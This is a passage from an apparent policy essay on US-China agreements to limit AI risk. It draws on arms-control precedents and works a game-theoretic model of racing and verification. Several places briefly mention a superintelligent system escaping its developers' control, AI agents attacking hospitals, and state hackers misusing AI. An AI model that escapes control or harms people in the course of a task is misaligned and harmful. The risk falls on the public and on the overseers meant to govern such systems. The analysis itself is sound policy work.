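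Plutonium accounting would not work for a dangerous AI model because it relies on theft reducing the stock. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, so inspectors could compare a company's files with its declaration every day and never find anything missing.

### Resolution 1540 and national laws

The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention mainly bind governments. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted running a network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of its suppliers had operated in countries whose laws barely covered what they did. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials also feared that terrorists would be the next to buy such technology.

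In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to make and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and to control related materials and exports. China agreed after the sponsors removed a reference to interdiction that could have been used to justify stopping ships. India and others outside the Council disliked having 15 countries make law for everyone.

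States choose their own legal methods, so a customs office, a health ministry and a security service can each do part of the work. A Council committee collects national reports and helps arrange assistance, but it cannot inspect or punish anyone. Nearly all UN members have reported at least once, but the quality of their laws varies widely. A report that a country has passed a law does not show that its border guards apply it.

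This approach suits misuse by terrorists, which Washington and Beijing both say they fear. A similar resolution could require each country to stop developers under its jurisdiction from helping non-state actors make weapons, and each government could present the law at home in its own terms. It would also have an advantage over the original resolution, because most of the strongest AI models come from just two countries, while almost any country can have a careless exporter of laboratory equipment.

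Such laws would still not reach open-weight copies that people had already downloaded, or hackers who work for a government.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest recent test between the United States and China was over state hacking. American officials described Chinese hacking of companies as theft on a vast scale, and in 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such hacking. Beijing denied stealing anything and said China was a major victim of hacking. By September 2015, the Obama administration was preparing sanctions, and Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington.

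During the visit, the two presidents announced that neither government would hack to steal business secrets to help its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage against governments. China said it had never engaged in such commercial theft, so it could make the promise without admitting anything.

Ministers agreed to set up a cybercrime hotline, which Miller includes in his list of newer hotlines, and to meet twice a year to review cases. Neither side could inspect the other's hackers. American intelligence agencies and private security companies watched for intrusions but disagreed about what they saw.

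CrowdStrike, one of those companies, reported an attempted intrusion by Chinese state-linked hackers on the day after the announcement. Within three weeks it had seen attempts against seven American technology and drug companies. In June 2016 its competitor FireEye reported that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline had begun in 2014, before the promise, so it is weaker evidence that the promise worked than it first appears. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure as causes. The remaining hackers may also have become better at hiding their intrusions.

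Any improvement was short-lived. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing business secrets from companies in many countries.

The promise probably reduced some commercial theft for a while, mostly because sanctions were a real possibility. But a breach is hard to prove when the rule depends on the thief's purpose. The group in Anthropic's 2025 account attacked technology firms and chemical manufacturers. To show that this broke the promise, investigators would need evidence that the hackers meant to pass what they took to Chinese companies. A rule for AI misuse would be easier to apply if it banned attacks on specific targets, such as hospitals, regardless of motive.

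### Telling two missiles apart

Some arms control treaties allowed rivals to inspect each other closely. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It removed both the Soviet SS-20s that Western Europeans feared and the American missiles in West Germany that Moscow feared because they could strike Soviet territory within minutes.

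The treaty also left inspectors with a problem. It banned the SS-20 but allowed another Soviet missile, the longer-range SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains how inspectors could tell them apart. Warheads emit neutrons, and the SS-20 carried three warheads while the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could identify the missile by measuring the pattern of neutrons from outside, without taking apart a warhead or learning how it worked.

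AI inspectors have nothing like this. Suppose a treaty banned only models that can design a pathogen. A banned model and an allowed one might be files of the same size, running on the same chips, and neither would emit a physical signal that revealed what it could do. Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the file, to prove that a company was running the model they had tested. But they could not tell from the fingerprint whether the model was dangerous, and even a harmless update would change it.

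AI models are also easier to change than missiles. A developer can retrain an approved model over a weekend, but Soviet engineers could not have turned an SS-25 into an SS-20 in that time. Fujimoto and Benz hope that research into how models work internally will eventually give inspectors something to measure, though they think it is far from producing evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

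### Treaties that have ended

The INF Treaty collapsed despite good inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. The collapse did not undo the earlier destruction, so a treaty can do lasting good even if it eventually ends.

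Most other limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals have also ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 never took effect, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

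The hotline, the notification convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT remain in force. They have mostly required the great powers to give up less than the treaties that ended did. This is a reason to expect an AI incident channel to last longer than a cap on training, but not a reason to expect it to achieve as much.

| Arrangement | How governments described the threat at home | What they agreed | How they checked | What happened |
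|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | US: accident and miscalculation. USSR: surprise attack | A direct line between leaders | Regular tests | Still in service; has carried reassurance and threats |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | US Navy: safety. Soviet Navy: safety and its own standing | Rules of behaviour on the high seas | Mutual observation and yearly reviews | Fewer incidents, on mostly American evidence |
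| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | USSR: an accident exploited by Western propaganda. Western Europe: contaminated food | Prompt warning of other countries | No inspections; neighbours' radiation monitors | Widely accepted; nobody admitted the 2017 release |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | US: uncontrollable weapons of little use. USSR, in public: a step to disarmament | A complete ban | No inspections | Large secret Soviet programme; protocol failed in 2001 |
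| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear powers: more nuclear states. Others: unequal access | No new nuclear states, in return for civilian technology and talks on disarmament | IAEA inspections | Nine nuclear-armed states; Iraq cheated and North Korea left |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | US: terrorists. Critics: a few countries making law for all | National laws against spread to non-state actors | National reports | Nearly universal reporting; uneven laws |
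| Commercial hacking promise, 2015 | US: theft from companies. China: itself a victim | No hacking for commercial gain | Intelligence agencies and security companies | A disputed decline, then renewed accusations |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Western Europe: SS-20s. USSR: American missiles close to its territory | Destruction of a class of missiles | Intrusive inspections | 2,692 missiles destroyed; US left in 2019 |

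### What carries over to AI

In all these cases, the governments described the threat differently at home and agreed anyway. The successes differed from the failures more often in whether a party could gain by cheating and whether anyone would notice. A Soviet captain gained little by colliding with an American destroyer, and the Americans would certainly have noticed, whereas Soviet biologists could hide their work for almost two decades. The sample is biased towards agreement, though, because it leaves out talks that produced nothing, such as the 1958 conference on surprise attack. Why states so seldom limit their own weapons needs a separate explanation.

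Reciprocal notification transfers most easily to AI. It lets each side keep its own view of the danger, and governments could adapt wording from the 1986 nuclear accident convention. Governments have also reached such agreements quickly after scares. The superpowers signed the hotline memorandum eight months after the Cuban crisis, and the 1986 convention came five months after Chernobyl. The AI incident channel came two months after the attack on Hugging Face but, unlike the nuclear agreements, does not yet have a detailed text.

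Resolution 1540 has each state implement its obligations through its own laws, and this method also fits AI well. China could assign the work to its internet regulator and the United States could assign it to the Treasury, so long as both produced the same result, such as a model that refuses to help a terrorist group with a pathogen. The two governments would have to compare results as well as laws, and the Resolution 1540 committee has no power to compare results.

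Arms control based on counting weapons applies only partly to AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argues that counting missiles is far easier than counting algorithms or finding out everything an algorithm can do, and that the line between civilian and military use is clearer for nuclear technology. He is right about models, but inspectors enforcing a cap on training would count chips.

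Another difference is that states owned the ships and missiles covered by earlier agreements. Admirals could order their captains to keep their distance, and the superpowers could destroy their own missiles. American AI models belong to competing private companies, so a promise by the US government means little until a law or contract binds the companies. An agreement can still cover private businesses. The 1986 convention applies to the many nuclear plants run by power companies, because governments already licensed those plants and could demand information. The US government has so far ruled out licences for frontier models.

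Nuclear weapons also changed slowly enough for diplomacy. Sullivan points out that negotiators broadly knew what a new bomb or missile could do, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI will transform the world in a few years or several decades. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took four years from proposal to signature, and the IAEA took six years to change its rules after the discovery in Iraq. Sullivan says the one-sentence 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year. Beijing distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so China would appear to break with a partner by agreeing.

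A detailed AI treaty negotiated at that speed might describe systems that nobody uses any more. The annual naval reviews suggest a way to avoid this. The 1972 agreement set out a few general rules, and the two navies dealt with new problems as they arose, starting at the first review. That review produced a protocol protecting merchant ships within a year of signature. An AI agreement could set out the duty to warn and who is responsible for it, and let specialists who meet every few months decide which incidents must be reported.

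## Whether states that judge the danger differently can both gain from an agreement

The American and Soviet navies wanted fewer collisions for different reasons, but both thought collisions were harmful. With AI, one government may consider a disaster fairly likely while the other considers it remote. The following example uses invented numbers to show when both would still gain from an agreement, so the pattern matters more than any single result.

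### Two states and one risk

Two states each choose either to race, developing AI as fast as they can, or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and neither pulls ahead. A state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with −1. Each state that races also adds a chance *q* of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20.

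| What happens | Value to a state before any disaster | Chance of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | *q* | 5 − 20*q* |
| Only the other races | −1 | *q* | −1 − 20*q* |
| Both race | 2 | 2*q* | 2 − 40*q* |

If the other state holds back, racing is the better choice when 5 − 20*q* is more than 3, or *q* is below 0.10. If the other state races, racing is the better choice when 2 − 40*q* is more than −1 − 20*q*, or *q* is below 0.15. So a state that estimates *q* at below 0.10 always races, and one that estimates it at above 0.15 always holds back. Between those values, a state holds back only if the other does.

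Now suppose one state believes *q* is 0.12 and the other believes it is 0.05. The less worried state races. The more worried state would hold back if the other did, but since the other races, it races too. By their own estimates, the more worried state then expects −2.8 and the other expects 0. Each would get 3 if both held back, so both can see that they would gain from an agreement without settling who is right about the danger.

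A promise alone would not be enough. If the less worried state raced in secret while the other kept its word, it would expect 5 − 1 = 4, which is better than the 3 it gets from complying. Suppose the two states check on each other, and both return to racing if either discovers cheating. The less worried state values an open race at 0, so if the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) to it. Once *p* is above 25 per cent, cheating is worth less than 3 and the state complies.

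The more worried state has no reason to cheat, since racing alone would give it a payoff of only 2.6. But it will hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other state is doing so too, so checks matter most in the less worried state.

A 25 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating not worth the risk, but a state that cheated anyway would still go undiscovered three times out of four. In Gan's more detailed model, where deterring cheating takes a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a secret programme would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wants to protect itself from cheating, not just discourage it, needs much closer monitoring.

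### When the numbers change

The result depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. If racing alone brought 10 instead of 5, the less worried state would comply only if the chance of discovery were above 67 per cent, and the more worried state would be tempted to cheat too. At 20, the less worried state would comply only if the chance were above 84 per cent. Someone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance would value a lead even more and want almost perfect checks.

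A state may also expect to win the race. Suppose the leading state thinks an open race would bring it 4 before counting the expected loss from a disaster, and puts *q* at only 0.02. It would then expect 3.2 from racing and refuse an agreement worth 3, however good the checks were. Gan finds a similar effect. If the leader expected 55 per cent instead of half of the strategic control from a contested race, Gan's agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19.

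American chip controls are in effect an attempt to race alone. If the controls stopped China from racing, the less worried state in the example would get 4, which is more than it would get from the agreement. If they failed, it would be in an open race and get 0. On these numbers, it should prefer controls to an agreement only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the controls will work. That confidence is harder to justify when Chinese models are only months behind.

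More fear does not always help either. A state that puts *q* at 0.20 would hold back even after catching the other cheating, because it expects −5 from holding back and −6 from racing. Its threat to resume racing is not credible, and a partner that knows this can cheat without fearing that response. The frightened state needs some other penalty, and MIRI's draft, written by people who are very worried, provides for others, including sanctions and the loss of chips.

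Discovering cheating also has to lead to a response. NIPP (2026), a think tank that has long criticised arms control and published Dodge and Hochberg's case against it, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The United States did eventually leave the INF Treaty over Russian violations, but only about five years after it first publicly accused Russia. In the example, if a government acted on only half the cheating it found, the required chance of discovery would double to 50 per cent.

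### When a rival loses control

The example assumes that a disaster hurts both states equally, whoever causes it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that this is true of the worst kind of loss of control. They say a race to superintelligence would pose three risks to the United States: China might overtake it, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI. A superintelligent system that escaped its American developers could endanger China as much as America, so no state has an interest in its rival losing control.

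Rendall and colleagues conclude that each government has a reason to share methods for keeping AI under control, even without an agreement. As a precedent, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one country solved alignment and shared its solution, others would probably adopt it.

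Sharing safety research could make a race less dangerous but an agreement harder to keep. Suppose a new method cut the chance of disaster from 0.12 to 0.05 and both states accepted those figures. An open race would then be worth 0 to each of them instead of −2.8, but both would have a reason to cheat on an agreement, which neither had at 0.12. The two governments would therefore need better checks as their systems became safer.

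The argument that no state gains from AI misuse or loss of control also covers only part of the problem. It applies to a terrorist's pathogen, which could spread to both countries, but a government that hacks its rival wants to harm only that rival. The argument is weaker for small failures too. If a Chinese company's agents damaged only Chinese hospitals, some American politicians would probably treat it as proof that China cannot be trusted with AI.

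Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Chinese leaders, at least in public, do not obviously talk or act as if they want to get there first. They attribute the idea of a race mostly to Americans, including technology companies that benefit from it. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide. But Rendall and colleagues are right that believing in a race could cause one. If both states in the example put *q* at 0.12, each would do whatever it expected the other to do, whether that was to race or to hold back.

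### Checks that reveal too much

So far this section has assumed that checks have no downside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what checks reveal. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible in their model, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who visit a base to count missiles may also learn how to attack it.

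Suppose that the 25 per cent chance of discovery in the worked example required inspectors in every large data centre. The inspected state would be right to refuse if the inspectors would learn enough for their government to sabotage those centres and gain more than the 3 it gets from the agreement. Limiting inspectors to a few rooms might be safe, but they might then discover only 10 per cent of cheating. The two states would then have no agreement, although both wanted one.

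Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through espionage.

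The problem is worse when a banned activity resembles a civilian one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma states face in trying to curb military uses of a technology without losing its civilian benefits. AI chips are an extreme case because the same chips can work for a bank and an army on the same day.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspections reveal less in a country where private companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them than in one whose government hides much more. In the second kind of country, inspectors might also learn about corruption, the true state of the economy or divisions in the army. The Chinese government would therefore probably see equal access to data centres in Texas and Guizhou as a larger concession than the American government would, even though American companies have more valuable models to steal.

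The naval treaties suggest starting with limits that each side can mostly check from outside. A very large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. That would help states check a limit on new construction, but would help much less with a rule about what the chips inside may be used for.

### Washington after the midterms

People within a state also judge the danger differently. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes many international negotiations as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign counterpart at one table, while the legislators, agencies and interest groups who have to accept the result sit at another. Putnam calls the agreements these domestic groups would accept a "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

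A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can help a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, for example, American officials warned Panama that the treaty would need 67 senators' votes. Domestic opposition also creates a problem that checks cannot solve. A leader may intend to keep a promise but be unable to deliver it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the new members take office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said in a Bloomberg report, republished by The Straits Times, that they are signalling a push for strict export controls on advanced chips. That push would make it harder for the White House to offer Beijing what it wants most, access to chips, in exchange for limits on AI.

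The administration is divided too. According to the same report in The Straits Times, officials in Beijing believe that splits within Trump's team are behind the latest curbs, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. But Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments helped draft those curbs, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. Chinese negotiators cannot easily tell whose promises would hold if officials in Washington disagree again.

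Domestic regulation could make American promises about incidents more reliable. The White House has ruled out compulsory licences, while California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents, the president could promise China a prompt warning and be much more likely to deliver it. Congress could also pass a law ruling out the concession Beijing most wants, though Trump could veto either measure.

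Much now depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" the countries would never have a problem, The Straits Times reported. Trump has two years left in office, and the trade truce expires sooner, on 10 January 2027. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A later president would have even less reason to feel bound by Trump's friendship with Xi.

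Domestic divisions can also make agreement easier. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam shows that a minority in each government already wanted these policies and used foreign pressure to get them adopted. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant. The governments kept almost every promise. Similarly, American officials who want compulsory incident reporting could argue that the channel with China requires it, and Chinese scientists who worry about loss of control could make the same argument in Beijing.

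Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval can make arms control more likely. A state that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement, but if upheaval makes it less sure, an agreement with strict checks may become worth trying. After the Republicans lost ground in the 1986 midterms, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers noted that President Ronald Reagan was in trouble at home. A year later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty. Vaynman admits that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce.

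The comparison with 2026 is only partly encouraging. Reagan's weakness gave Moscow reason to hope for a softer American policy, but the Democrats' position on chips may instead convince Beijing that both parties are hostile. Such an agreement would also need strict checks, which are especially hard for China to accept.

### What Beijing has to protect

Chinese leaders need ministries, security services and companies to carry out what they sign. Putnam uses "ratification" for any process of winning such domestic support, in a democracy or not, and mentions the special role of Japan's military in accepting a naval treaty in 1930. An agreement on AI would have to protect economic growth and the party's control to be accepted in Beijing.

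A government that wants growth will prefer rules that barely slow it. China can promise to report accidents and still spread AI through its economy, but a cap on training or a ban on open-weight release would interfere with that plan. It might accept a cap in exchange for more chips, which could make up for what its companies lost, but the new Congress makes that exchange less likely.

Party control in China makes some rules easier to agree on and others harder. The party has its own reasons to want systems that people can shut down, so it should fairly easily accept a rule requiring human approval or an off switch. It would be less willing to admit foreign inspectors, who might see things that Beijing hides from its own citizens. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" would suit China better than an auditor who can walk around and ask questions.

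Foreigners also find it harder to tell what Beijing can accept than what Washington can. An American negotiator who cites domestic opposition can point to public vote counts. A Chinese negotiator can say the security services would object, but the Americans may not know whether this is a real obstacle or a bargaining tactic.

### How vague an agreement can be

Vague wording enlarges both win-sets, because each leader can explain the same text differently at home. The two names for the AI dialogue are an example. But such an agreement may be hard to keep. Putnam writes that the negotiators in Bonn seemed to trust each other's promises as long as each promise was "clear and within his power".

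Unclear rules produce false accusations. In the worked example, suppose a state that kept the rules was still accused of cheating one time in five, and both states then went back to racing. Keeping the agreement would then be worth 2.4 instead of 3 to the less worried state. To deter that state from cheating, the chance that cheating led to an accusation would have to rise from 25 to 40 per cent. Coe and Vaynman leave this problem out of their model, in which monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false alarm.

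Bessent's two versions of the rule on military AI could cause this kind of dispute. If a Chinese drone chose its own target in a small operation, Washington could call it a breach and Beijing could deny it, and both could believe they were right.

An agreement can be vague about names and reasons with little harm. The two governments can disagree about whether the technology is "super intelligence" or whether the United States is ahead, and still send the same warning by the same deadline. Vague duties are more dangerous, especially when they depend on the phrase "loss of control", which the two sides use differently. If negotiators cannot agree in time for a summit on which incidents require a warning, they could sign a general duty to warn and give specialists a few months to list the incidents. Without that deadline, the governments would end up arguing about what belongs on the list when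 the first real incident happened.

### After a serious incident

A frightening incident could raise a government's estimate of the danger. If the less worried state raised its estimate from 0.05 to 0.12, it would no longer gain by cheating, and an agreement would need much less checking. The two states would still have to trust each other enough to stop racing at the same time.

But the states might draw different lessons from an incident. Suppose each still thinks its own programme carries a risk of 0.05 but puts the rival's at 0.20. Each would then value an open race at −3, so both would gain even more from an agreement. The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall to about 14 per cent, because a return to racing would be a worse punishment.

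Both states can still gain from an agreement when each blames the other, but blame can make the politics much harder. Each government would tell its public that the other side's AI was the problem. A leader who then signed equal limits would have to explain why their country was accepting the same rules as the country they had blamed. Washington might instead demand limits only on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing only on American agents.

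Governments reached agreements within months of the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, but Chinese officials did not take American calls after the aircraft collision near Hainan or after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In the Cuban crisis, both leaders feared the same war, and the Soviet Union was the first victim of Chernobyl. In the two later cases, one side could say that the other's aircraft had no right to be there.

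If an American company's AI agents shut down hospitals in both the United States and China and Washington reported it first, Beijing could more easily treat the event as a shared danger. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect an attack if the agents hit only Chinese hospitals and Beijing traced them to California on its own. American denials would then come too late to be very convincing. A warning within hours would give Chinese leaders some evidence that the US government had not planned the intrusion, though they could still blame the company.
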